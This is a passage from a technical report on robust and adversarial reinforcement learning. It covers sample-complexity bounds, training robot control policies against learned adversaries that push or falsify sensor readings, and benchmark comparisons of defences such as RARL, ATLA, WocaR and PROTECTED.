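Under total variation, robust learning never needs more data than ordinary learning, apart from the omitted factors, and a radius below about 1 − γ makes no difference. The reason is that the adversary can always move probability to the worst state. Let M be the highest robust value of any state, m the lowest and σ the radius. From any state, the adversary can send the process to the worst state with probability σ, so M ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − σ)M + σm]. Subtracting m from both sides and rearranging gives

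$$M - m \le \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-\sigma)}$$

For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the values of two states can differ by up to about 4.8, compared with 100 in ordinary learning. When states have similar values, mistakes about where an action leads matter less, so the learner needs fewer samples to avoid serious ones.

Rare events probably explain the chi-squared result. A chi-squared adversary with radius 1 can raise the probability q of a disaster to q + √(q(1 − q)). A disaster with a nominal chance of 1 in 10,000 then becomes about 1% likely, while one with no chance stays impossible. The learner has to tell these two cases apart, which can take tens of thousands of samples. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the worst-case chance is about 20% in both cases.

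Shi and colleagues proved that no method can use substantially fewer samples than these formulas give, for total variation at almost any radius and for chi-squared at a radius of about 1. At other chi-squared radii, their method needs more samples than they could prove necessary. For very large radii, the number of samples required grows in proportion to the radius.

A low data requirement is a poor reason to choose total variation. The learner needs fewer samples partly because the adversary makes the choice of policy matter less, and the resulting policy may guard against jumps that no real opponent could cause. Shi and colleagues also extend their results to learning from a fixed set of past records. The number of samples needed then depends on one over the share of records taken up by the rarest combination of state and action, instead of on n. This is a serious limitation against an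 opponent, since records of ordinary operation may contain very few of the situations that an opponent would try to create.

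## Reinforcement learning with an adversary that pushes the system

Robust value iteration needs a value for every state, which is impossible for a simulated walking robot with 17 continuous state variables and six motors. Adversarial training replaces the exact minimum with a second learner. One neural network controls the robot, another pushes it, and both improve by trial and error.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

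*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea in robust control that a modeling error acts like an extra force. Higher friction than expected, for example, acts like a push at the point of contact against the direction of motion. Designers cannot list every way a real robot may differ from its simulation, but they can train a policy to withstand pushes and hope that it will also handle those differences.

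Their method, RARL, is a zero-sum game. At each step the policy μ and the adversary ν both observe the state $s_t$ and choose their moves, $a_t$ and $w_t$, at the same time. The simulator computes the next state and a reward $r$, which the policy receives and the adversary loses. The objective is

$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, w_t) \right]$$

Solving this game exactly takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. RARL instead alternates between two steps:

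1. Freeze the adversary, run a batch of simulations and adjust the policy to raise the reward. Repeat this a set number of times.
2. Freeze the policy, run new simulations and adjust the adversary to lower the reward, again a set number of times.

The designer chooses where the adversary can push and how hard. With a force limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. With a very high limit, the adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task, and the policy learns nothing. Pinto and colleagues compare the limit to the fraction α in conditional value at risk, since a stronger adversary concentrates training on a worse fraction of runs. Unlike the H∞ game, which penalizes the adversary for the energy of the disturbance, RARL has no penalty for pushes within the limit.

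Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and trained 50 policies for each, from different random starting points (seeds). The table shows the average and standard deviation of the reward for the best policy from each method, with no adversary present.

| Robot | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Center of the pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
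| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 ± 2 | 3,590 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | Center of the body | 358 ± 2 | 354 ± 2 |

Under nominal conditions, RARL scored 7% higher than ordinary training on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but about 1% lower on Hopper and Swimmer. Since no policy can beat the expected-value optimum under those conditions, ordinary training must have stopped short of it on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the pushes probably helped the learner find a better gait. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on all four of the harder robots, including Hopper, where its results also varied much less between seeds.

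Pinto and colleagues then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies did better than the ordinary ones, which the researchers attribute to training against similar adversaries. The learned pushes made physical sense. When the cart stood still and the pole was tilting, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up and risk running out of track.

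The last tests had no adversary, but the robots' mass or friction differed from training. RARL policies again kept more of their reward. This is surprising for Hopper's mass, because extra mass in the torso acts like a force on the torso, and Hopper's adversary could push only the foot. Either the protection extended beyond the uncertainty set, or it came from the generally better training that the undisturbed scores suggest.

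### One adversary or several

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, argue that a policy trained against one adversary may learn to beat only that adversary. They describe a robot that walks east while the wind blows from the north or the south. Suppose the wind w can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the robot leans by b to counter it, and the loss is (w − b)². The policy with the smallest worst-case loss is b = 0, whose loss never exceeds 1.

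Suppose the adversary starts at w = 1. The robot learns b = 1 and its loss falls to zero. A learner that improves by small steps now has almost nothing to gain, since reducing the wind to 0.9 raises the loss only to 0.01. Training appears to have succeeded, but the robot loses 1 on a calm day and 4 if the wind comes from the other side. With two adversaries, one at each extreme, the average loss is

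$$\frac{(1-b)^2 + (-1-b)^2}{2} = 1 + b^2$$

which is lowest at b = 0. Each adversary also stays at its own extreme, because a small step toward the middle would reduce the loss it causes. A single adversary that drew a new random wind at every step would not have the same effect, because the gusts would cancel out over time and the robot would never prepare for a steady wind.

RAP, a method from Vinitsky and colleagues, picks one adversary at random from a small group at the start of each episode and updates each adversary only on the episodes in which it took part. The adversaries add a disturbance to the robot's motor commands, up to a quarter of the largest command the policy can give. Policies trained with one adversary scored well against it but far worse against adversaries from other training runs, while policies trained with three adversaries did well against both their own and those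 from other runs.

Across a grid of mass and friction values, ordinary training averaged 1,182 on Hopper and 5,659 on HalfCheetah, while training with one adversary averaged 1,094 and 5,593. A single adversary can therefore reduce robustness, although both drops are small. With three adversaries, the Hopper score was 2,039.

In eight further tests, some body parts had high friction and others had low friction. The table shows each method's average and lowest scores across these tests. Domain randomization is an expected-value method that draws a new mass and friction for every training run and maximizes the average reward.

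| Robot | Ordinary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 / 410 | 913 / 490 | 1,598 / 600 | 1,565 / 580 | 1,636 / 1,560 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 / 4,400 | 5,664 / 5,110 | 6,046 / 4,960 | 6,406 / 5,560 | 3,656 / 2,800 |
| Ant | 2,908 / 130 | 3,206 / 420 | 3,272 / 210 | 3,203 / 160 | 3,613 / 700 |

Policies trained against a group of adversaries had clearly better average scores than those trained against one on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but not on Ant. On Hopper, the policies trained against three adversaries scored above 2,000 in five tests but about 600 in the other three, where ordinary training scored about 550.

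Domain randomization had the best average and the best lowest score on two of the three robots, even though it optimizes an average. It had the advantage of training on the same range of friction values from which the tests took their extremes. On HalfCheetah it failed because its policy specialized in slippery ground at the expense of everything else. When Vinitsky and colleagues trained it on a less extreme range of friction, 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value instead of 0.1 to 0.9, it was the most robust method. Expected-value training can therefore protect well against errors in the model if the designer chooses the cases carefully. (None of these eight tests included an opponent.)

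On Hopper, the held-out score rose with up to three adversaries and then generally declined as more were added. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of training data constant, so each adversary in a larger group trained on less. This may have caused the decline, but they did not prove it. They suspect that Pinto and colleagues had more success with one adversary because Pinto's team chose by hand where it could push.

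### Training against the worst of a group

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, also use a group of adversaries but concentrate on the most harmful ones. In each round, their method, ROLAH, estimates the policy's return against every adversary and updates only the k adversaries against which the return is lowest. It then estimates the returns again and trains the policy against the k adversaries that now give the lowest returns.

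Dong and colleagues' theory begins with a group of fixed adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has a probability p of landing close enough to the worst adversary, then m draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^m$. For p = 1%, 299 draws give a 95% chance that at least one lands close enough, but for p of one in a million it takes about 3 million. A neural network adversary has thousands of weights, so p is likely to be tiny, and Dong and colleagues therefore let the adversaries learn.

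Averaging over k adversaries, instead of preparing only for the worst, is also meant to make the policy less pessimistic. But if every adversary were a perfect best response, all of them would do the same damage and the average would equal the worst case. The averaging makes a difference only because the adversaries are imperfect. The method therefore has the same goal as RARL, and its advantage comes from how training proceeds.

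Dong and colleagues froze the trained policies and trained new adversaries against each one, with ten random seeds. The table gives normalized returns, first without a disturbance and then against the new adversaries.

| Robot | Ordinary | RARL (one adversary) | RAP (random member of a group) | ROLAH (worst k of a group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
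| HalfCheetah | 0.77 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.68 |

Training with one adversary helped on Hopper but hardly at all on the other two robots. On HalfCheetah it lowered the nominal score by 0.05 and raised the score against a new adversary by 0.03, and both differences are small compared with the spread between runs. By the formula C / (C + L), that trade would be worthwhile only if the chance of meeting such an adversary were above about 62%. RAP was worse than ordinary training on Walker2d in both conditions. ROLAH roughly doubled or tripled the ordinary policy's score against a new adversary, with almost no loss in nominal score on any robot. However, its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21 on HalfCheetah and 0.23 on Walker2d.

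On Hopper, Dong and colleagues also tried updating every adversary in each round. The resulting policy did much worse, even against the strongest adversary in its own training group. One possible reason is that adversaries that aren't updated in a round keep their old attacks, so the policy faces those attacks again if it forgets how to handle them.

### Why training becomes unstable

Training can fail when the adversary improves faster than the policy. The adversary learns to knock the robot over immediately, and the policy then spends its training on states where the robot is on the ground and its actions make little difference. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, recorded the states that a simulated walker visited during RARL training. In many of them, the walker's torso was low, its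 balance was poor and its speed was near zero.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports three failures from training a driving policy in a zero-sum game. The policy sometimes became too cautious to drive well, and sometimes it never recovered from early failures. In other cases the adversary always pushed as hard as it could, because it was not penalized for pushing, and the policy learned to handle only that predictable disturbance.

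Instability can occur even in linear systems with quadratic costs, the simplest case in control theory. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar which found that RARL can be unstable and struggle to converge there. The one-state plant from the robust control section, x' = x + u + w, shows one way this can happen. Suppose the adversary's price on energy is γ² with γ = 1.2, and training starts from the average-optimal gain of 2.41. If the adversary pushes with w = ax, its payoff from a start at x = 1 is

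$$\frac{1 + 2.41^2 - 1.44\,a^2}{2\,(1.41 - a)}$$

As a approaches 1.41, the denominator goes to zero while the numerator stays near 4, so the payoff grows without limit and the adversary has no best response to learn. The better it trains, the more violent the system becomes. The same happens for every gain below about 6.39, although the optimal gain for this game, 7.01, is stable.

A designer can avoid this by starting with a weaker adversary. At γ = 2, the adversary's best payoff against the gain of 2.41 is finite because that gain's worst-case amplification, 1.85, is below 2. The optimal gain at γ = 2 is 3.10, which has an amplification of 1.55, so the designer can then lower γ to 1.6 and repeat the process down to 1.2. Several newer methods use a similar schedule. CAT increases the adversary's strength in stages, and QARL gradually makes the adversary's choices more rational.

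### Holding the adversary back

Other fixes change the adversary's reward. Ma and colleagues trained a policy to drive a simulated car to a randomly chosen lane on an empty three-lane road. The adversary could disturb acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. Their modified game is not zero-sum, because the adversary receives the negative of the policy's reward plus a bonus of 3 at every step for each of the two disturbances it keeps below its limit. Early in training, the policy fails whatever the adversary does, so the adversary gets more reward by pushing gently. As the policy improves, only stronger pushes make it fail, and causing those failures becomes worth losing the bonus.

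Ma and colleagues combined this reward with two training methods, RARL and fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the average of the other's past behavior. They then froze the policies and trained a new adversary against each. The ordinary policy began with a high reward and no collisions, but its performance fell quickly as the adversary improved. The policy trained with fictitious self-play and the modified reward never left the road. RARL policies earned about as much reward as the ordinary one, and the modified reward lowered their collision rate. Ma and colleagues trained one network per method, so chance may explain part of the difference. They chose the bonus of 3 because it worked best in their trials.

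Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, avoid a separate bonus by rewarding the adversary for efficiency. Write $J_1$ for the expected cost that the controller incurs and $J_2$ for the expected sum of the squared disturbances, both discounted. Their method, CoDRA, has the controller minimize and the adversary maximize

$$\ln \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \ln J_1 - \ln J_2$$

A stronger push now helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance. In a linear system that starts at rest and has a quadratic cost, doubling every push quadruples both quantities and leaves their ratio the same, so the adversary can gain by pushing at a better moment but not by pushing harder. The controller's updates still point in the same direction as before, toward a lower cost. The ratio resembles the one in H∞ control, but Lee and Lee point out that it doesn't offer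 the same guarantee, because it is measured under one learned adversary and not the worst possible disturbance.

Twenty policies per method were trained to balance a single or a double pendulum on a cart. On the double pendulum with no disturbance, CoDRA had an average cost of 0.08, compared with 0.91 for the next best method. Under a constant sideways force of 4 units, CoDRA's cost was 2.63, and the next best, RARL, had 5.13. CoDRA's pendulum fell in 8% of those runs, compared with 54% to 100% for the other methods in the main comparison. At a force of 6, beyond the limit of 5 used in training, the gap narrowed, with costs of 7.29 for CoDRA and 8.01 for RARL.

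On the single pendulum, CoDRA did no better than simpler methods. Its nominal cost was 1.91, compared with about 0.6 for RARL and ordinary training, although the differences were not statistically significant. Lee and Lee suggest that restraint helps most when a strong adversary can cause a fall from which the controller cannot recover. They also tried training with random pushes instead of a learned adversary. On the double pendulum, this was the second-best method at every force up to 2, and its average cost over a range of altered masses was statistically indistinguishable from CoDRA's.

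They removed the adversary before testing, so their tests measure how well the policies handle steady forces and altered masses and do not estimate a worst case.

Wu and colleagues' method, RACER, restrains the adversary only in risky states by reducing its reward, for example in proportion to how far the robot's torso has dropped below a threshold. RACER builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that keeps two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one. Under attack the two estimates drift apart and the lower one becomes too pessimistic, so RACER adds a penalty for large differences between them.

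After training, Wu and colleagues froze each policy and trained an adversary against it. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over five seeds.

| Task | RARL | CAT | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 229 ± 24 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 144 ± 71 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 193 ± 14 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
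| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 301.1 ± 21.5 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest average on every task, but with five seeds its lead over the next best method never exceeded 1.5 standard errors, so the results are suggestive at best. CAT, which strengthens the adversary in stages, did worse than plain RARL on all four tasks.

Wu and colleagues did not attack the ordinarily trained policies because, they said, ordinary training has no adversary. But a tester can train an adversary against any frozen policy, as Dong and colleagues did. Without that test, we can't tell whether adversarial training beats expected-value training against an adaptive opponent. On all four tasks, RACER also scored higher under attack than the ordinary policies did without an attack. This may be because the new adversaries were weak or because ordinary training worked poorly here.

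A restrained adversary makes learning easier, but a real opponent would have no reason to hold back when a robot is about to fall. With RACER's adversary, the policy trains less on attacks that knock down a robot that is already stumbling. A tester should therefore use a new adversary that is not penalized for dangerous states.

### Disturbances that training did not include

Designers often do not know what kind of disturbance a policy will meet. In a 2021 workshop paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues trained policies against two simple adversaries that could slightly shift the robot's next state. They then tested the policies after changing the robots' mass and friction, neither of which had varied in training. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the policies did better than ordinary ones over a wider range of conditions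 and lost almost no performance under nominal conditions. They showed little or no gain on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

The adversary's limit accounts for much of this difference. The same limit worked well for the first three robots but not for the other two. Stanton and colleagues suggest choosing the largest limit that does not noticeably lower the score in normal training. A designer can apply this rule without knowing the future disturbance, but on HalfCheetah and Humanoid it produces much the same policy as ordinary training.

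In the driving task, Ma and colleagues also tested their policies on cars that differed from the training car. One could change its steering angle by only 4.5 degrees per time step, and another had a different distance between its axles. Most of the adversarially trained policies drove less efficiently than the ordinary policy and left the road more often. The exception was again the policy trained by fictitious self-play with the modified reward, which was safer than the ordinary policy but earned slightly less reward. Training against pushes on the steering and accelerator was therefore not enough alone to prepare a policy for a car that responds differently.

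Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark meant to make such comparisons systematic. They argue that researchers usually design robust methods for one type of disturbance and test them in their own environments, which can make the methods look better than they are. The benchmark has more than 60 tasks, from simple walking robots to humanoids and teams of robots. A tester can disturb what the policy observes, the actions it takes or the environment itself, at every step or only occasionally. The disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack or a lasting change, such as lengthening a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. In one task, a second robot arm gets in the way while the first tries to open a door. In another setup, a large language model chooses the attacks.

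Gu and colleagues found serious weaknesses in both standard and robust algorithms. On the harder tasks, current methods often performed poorly even when the disturbance affected only one part of the process.

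## Reinforcement learning with falsified observations

An adversary can defeat a policy by altering only the information that the policy acts on. For example, a self-driving car that receives a false satellite position may steer into a wall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this threat as a state-adversarial decision process. The true state s changes as in an ordinary Markov decision process, but the policy sees a reading that an adversary, the falsifier, picks from a set B(s) of states close to s. In the experiments on simulated robots, B(s) contains every reading in which each rescaled sensor value is within a small radius of its true value. This radius is between 0.05 and 0.15 for the four robots discussed most below.

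A push changes the state, and the policy can see the result and correct for it. A falsifier leaves the state alone and hides it. The worst-case return V of a fixed policy π satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a) \left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

where ŝ is the false reading. This resembles the robust Bellman equation, but the minimum runs over readings, and there is no maximum over actions. A designer cannot choose the best action for each true state separately, because the policy's choice for one reading applies in every state that the falsifier can disguise as that reading.

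### Why no memoryless policy need be best everywhere

Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to three rooms in a circle. At each step, a robot stays or moves to the next room. It earns 1 for leaving room 1 or for staying in room 2 or 3, and γ is 0.99. Without a falsifier, the robot can earn the maximum return of 100 by leaving room 1 and then staying where it is. The table gives the returns when the falsifier can report any room.

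| Policy | Start in room 1 | Start in room 2 | Start in room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave room 1, stay in the others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy earns nothing because the falsifier reports room 2 when the robot is in room 1, and room 1 when it is anywhere else. To earn 100 starting from room 2, the robot must stay regardless of the reading. But a robot that always stays earns nothing starting from room 1, where choosing by coin toss earns 50, so no memoryless policy is best from every room.

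A designer can still choose a policy by deciding how to weigh the starting rooms. If each room is equally likely, always staying averages 66.7 and the coin toss averages 50. If the designer instead wants the best guarantee from any starting room, the coin toss ensures 50, while no deterministic memoryless policy ensures more than 33.

Memory can help too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that when the falsifier is fixed, earlier readings and actions carry information about the true state. In their small grid world, the falsifier could shift the robot's reported position by one cell. A robot following the policy that was optimal without a falsifier then repeatedly walked into a trap, even though that policy was computed exactly, without a neural network. A policy with eight memory states almost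 cancelled the attack, but it was computed for that one falsifier and might fail against a new one.

### Finding the strongest falsifier

The fresh-adversary test also works for falsified sensor readings. In each true state, the falsifier chooses a reading, the frozen policy responds with an action, and the world moves to a new state. The falsifier's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal solution is the most harmful falsifier. Searching for that falsifier requires running the policy but not access to its network.

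Planning ahead makes these falsifiers much stronger than earlier attacks, most of which chose each false reading for its immediate effect. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked a policy that controlled HalfCheetah, the running robot, after ordinary training with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The policy scored 7,117 without an attack, 5,486 with random noise in its readings and 489 under the strongest previous attack. The learned falsifier lowered the score to −660 by making the robot run backward.

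Even this search can fall well short of the worst case. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the falsifier has to choose 111 sensor values at every step, which is hard to learn. In 2021, one defended Ant policy scored 3,765 under the strongest attack then available. It scored 220 under PA-AD, a more efficient learned attack that Yanchao Sun and colleagues published later that year.

### Smoothing the policy

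One defence is to train the policy to act almost the same way on all readings near the true state. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper bounds the loss in return that a falsifier can cause by a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that an allowed false reading can produce. The bound motivates the method but guarantees little. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −R and R, the constant is about 19,800R, while a return cannot fall by more than 200R. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%.

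In practice, the designer adds a penalty to the training objective. For a robot with one motor, whose policy draws its command from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ, the penalty at each visited state is proportional to

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \frac{\left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The training program can search for the worst reading by gradient steps or use convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on how far a network's output can move. Convex relaxation can also certify individual actions. RADIAL, a method by Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues, builds its training loss from such limits.

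On some tasks, smoothing improves performance both with and without an attack. On Humanoid, the smoothed version of PPO (SA-PPO) scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, while ordinary PPO scored 5,271 and 884. The five attacks did not yet include a learned falsifier. In the Atari game Pong, a change of 1/255 in the brightness of each pixel lowered an ordinary policy's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest, while the smoothed policy still scored 21.

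The same paper shows that a cruder defence, training policies on readings falsified by a simple gradient attack, fails. On Hopper, the unattacked score fell from 3,168 to 174 when the attack acted on half of the training steps, and to 6 when it acted on all of them.

Smoothing does not stop a policy from taking the robot somewhere dangerous. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A policy for either route may respond only slightly to a false reading, but a slight deviation near the bomb is fatal. Stronger smoothing does not solve this problem. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues raised the smoothing penalty until the policy's score without attacks fell to 1,436, and it still did worse under attack than a policy trained against a learned falsifier.

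### Training against a learned falsifier

The 2021 paper's alternative is ATLA, which trains the policy and the falsifier in turn, as RARL does with a policy and an adversary that pushes the agent. The strongest versions use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, because memory helps against a fixed falsifier.

The parts contribute differently on different robots. The table gives the unattacked score and then the lowest score under the attacks of 2021.

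| Training | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Smoothing only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 / 976 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothing | 3,291 / 1,772 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

On Ant, most of the apparent gain came from adding smoothing, and the PA-AD attack removed nearly all of that gain. Sun and colleagues trained PA-ATLA against PA-AD, and it scored 2,986 on Ant under that attack.

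Alternating training roughly doubles the number of simulated steps, because the falsifier needs its own steps to train. The policy may also adapt too closely to the falsifier it trains against. Liang and colleagues found that a walker trained with PA-ATLA hopped on one leg, which they thought might be a sign of overfitting to one attacker. The policy trained with their own method learned to lower its body.

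### Estimating the worst case directly

Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR, dispenses with the training partner. For each state s it works out the set A(s) of actions that the policy could take on some allowed reading. A second value network then estimates the return from taking action a now if a falsifier misleads the policy at every later step:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a') \right]$$

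The network can learn an action's worst-case value from ordinary records of past play, because the formula does not require runs with attacks. The training objective combines this value with the action's ordinary value. WocaR also smooths the policy, more strongly in states where a bad action would greatly reduce the reward, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong.

Convex relaxation usually gives a set slightly larger than A(s), which makes the calculated worst case too pessimistic. An exact calculation with the larger set would therefore give a guaranteed return, but a neural network only approximates that calculation. A trained falsifier may miss the best attack, which makes its estimate of the worst case too optimistic. The convex relaxation method also took fewer training steps than the ATLA methods, half as many on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and three quarters as many on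 Ant.

### The defences compared on HalfCheetah

The next table compares the methods on HalfCheetah with a radius of 0.15. The last row is PROTECTED, a method from *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) that keeps several policies and switches between them. The 2021 learned falsifier produced the lowest score for ordinary PPO, and PA-AD produced the lowest score for each of the other methods. The break-even chance of an attack, C / (C + L), uses ordinary PPO as the baseline.

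| Method | Defence | No attack | Lowest score | Break-even chance | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 7,117 | −660 | | Liang and colleagues |
| SA-PPO | Smoothing | 3,632 | 2,512 | 52% | Liang and colleagues |
| RADIAL | Smoothing | 4,724 | 2,674 | 42% | Liang and colleagues |
| ATLA | Alternating, with smoothing | 6,157 | 2,576 | 23% | Liang and colleagues |
| PA-ATLA | Alternating | 6,289 | 3,840 | 16% | Liang and colleagues |
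| WocaR | Worst-case estimate, with smoothing | 6,032 | 4,269 | 18% | Liang and colleagues |
| PROTECTED | Several policies | 7,095 | 4,411 | 0.4% | Liu and colleagues |

On this robot, every method with a single policy loses some ordinary performance in exchange for protection against attacks. Smoothing alone loses the most, and SA-PPO makes sense only if an attack is more likely than not. WocaR scores 429 more than PA-ATLA under attack and 257 less without one, so PA-ATLA is the better of the two if the chance of an attack is below about 37%.

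These comparisons need some caution. The 2021 paper reports a lowest score of 4,806 for ATLA on HalfCheetah, but PA-AD did not exist then, so that score isn't comparable with the ones above. The PROTECTED scores come from its designers' training runs and attacks, while their paper's scores for the three rival methods are the same as Liang and colleagues'.

A broader search for attacks could also lower these scores. Liang and colleagues trained 100 falsifiers of each learned type against a policy, while Andam and colleagues used a much larger pool of attackers and reduced WocaR's score to −89 on a running robot. Differences in setup may explain part of the gap, but the ranking in the table could easily change.

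### Several policies instead of one

A policy trained for the worst case acts cautiously even when the falsifier is weak or absent. PROTECTED avoids committing to one level of caution by preparing a small set of policies in advance and choosing one at the start of each episode, based on the returns from earlier episodes.

The set should exclude dominated policies. Liu and colleagues call a policy dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every falsifier. In the left-right game from the start of the report, A and B are both undominated, since A earns the most if the opponent goes left and B earns the most if the opponent goes right. The guarded mixture is dominated because it is a mixture of A and B.

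PROTECTED finds such policies one at a time. It trains each new policy together with a falsifier, both to maximize the new policy's lead over the best existing policy under that falsifier. The falsifier therefore looks for conditions that the existing policies handle badly, which are often not the worst conditions overall.

During use, the method gives each policy a weight and draws one at random according to the weights. After the episode it credits the chosen policy with its return divided by the probability of having chosen it, which corrects for policies that it rarely tries. The weights grow exponentially with this credit. With K policies, T episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall against the best policy in the set is at most

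$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{T}}$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20% of the highest possible return. In the experiments, the method reliably identified the best policy within 800 episodes.

In the left-right game, this procedure would approach an average of 9 against the ordinary opponent and 5 against one who always goes right. It also protects against an opponent who adjusts to earlier rounds but cannot see the current draw. Whatever mix of moves that opponent plays, the better of A and B would have averaged at least 4.55 against it, and the procedure nearly matches that average. Repeated play therefore recovers most of the reward that a designer who must commit to one policy gives up for robustness.

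On all four robots in the main tests, PROTECTED scored higher than ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR, both without an attack and under PA-AD. On Ant, it scored 5,769 without an attack and 4,312 under PA-AD, compared with 5,596 and 3,164 for WocaR. But WocaR scored higher under the 2021 learned falsifier on HalfCheetah, with 5,365 to PROTECTED's 5,089. On Walker2d, PROTECTED scored 6,319 without an attack, while Zhang and colleagues reported 4,472 for ordinary PPO in 2021, so better training probably explains part of its advantage there.

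Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker that switched on and off during use, either at regular intervals or at random. On Ant, their method's average return stayed above that of WocaR and PA-ATLA. Three policies were enough to beat the rival methods under the PA-AD attack, and on Ant, using seven instead of three raised the score only from 4,303 to 4,338.

A small set of policies is not always enough. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies, where $H$ is the number of steps, leaves a large gap for some falsifier. With 20 steps, that is more than a million policies. PROTECTED also takes about twice as long to train as PA-ATLA or WocaR, and it needs an accurate measure of each episode's return, which an attacker might falsify too. Because it switches policies only between episodes, it cannot help a car that crashes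 in its first episode.

### Attacks that leave part of the reward

Another way to reduce excessive caution is to change the attacks used in training. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a January preprint, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed attack radius is too strong in some places and too weak in others. If a robot loses its position reading on a narrow bridge, it may have no way to cross, so it learns nothing from training there. The same attack in an open field is harmless.

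They limit the attack by its effect on the return. Let $Q_0$ be the best achievable return from a given state and action without an attack, and $Q_w$ the best achievable return under the worst attack. An allowed attack must leave a return of at least

$$Q_w + \alpha\,(Q_0 - Q_w)$$

within reach of a policy adapted to it. If a crossing is worth 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 requires that 68 remain achievable. The learner estimates the return for each attack strength and uses the largest strength that meets the limit as a guide.

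Schott and colleagues show that a safer action replaces a riskier one approximately when its worst-case gain L exceeds α/(1 − α) times its ordinary loss C, or equivalently when C / (C + L) is below 1 − α. Training with α = 0.6 therefore favors the actions a designer would choose if they expected the worst attack 40% of the time.

The experiments continued training an existing HalfCheetah policy against falsified readings, with three random seeds. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength did well only near that strength. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, but the method's policy with α = 0.6 scored higher than both kinds at every attack strength and without an attack.

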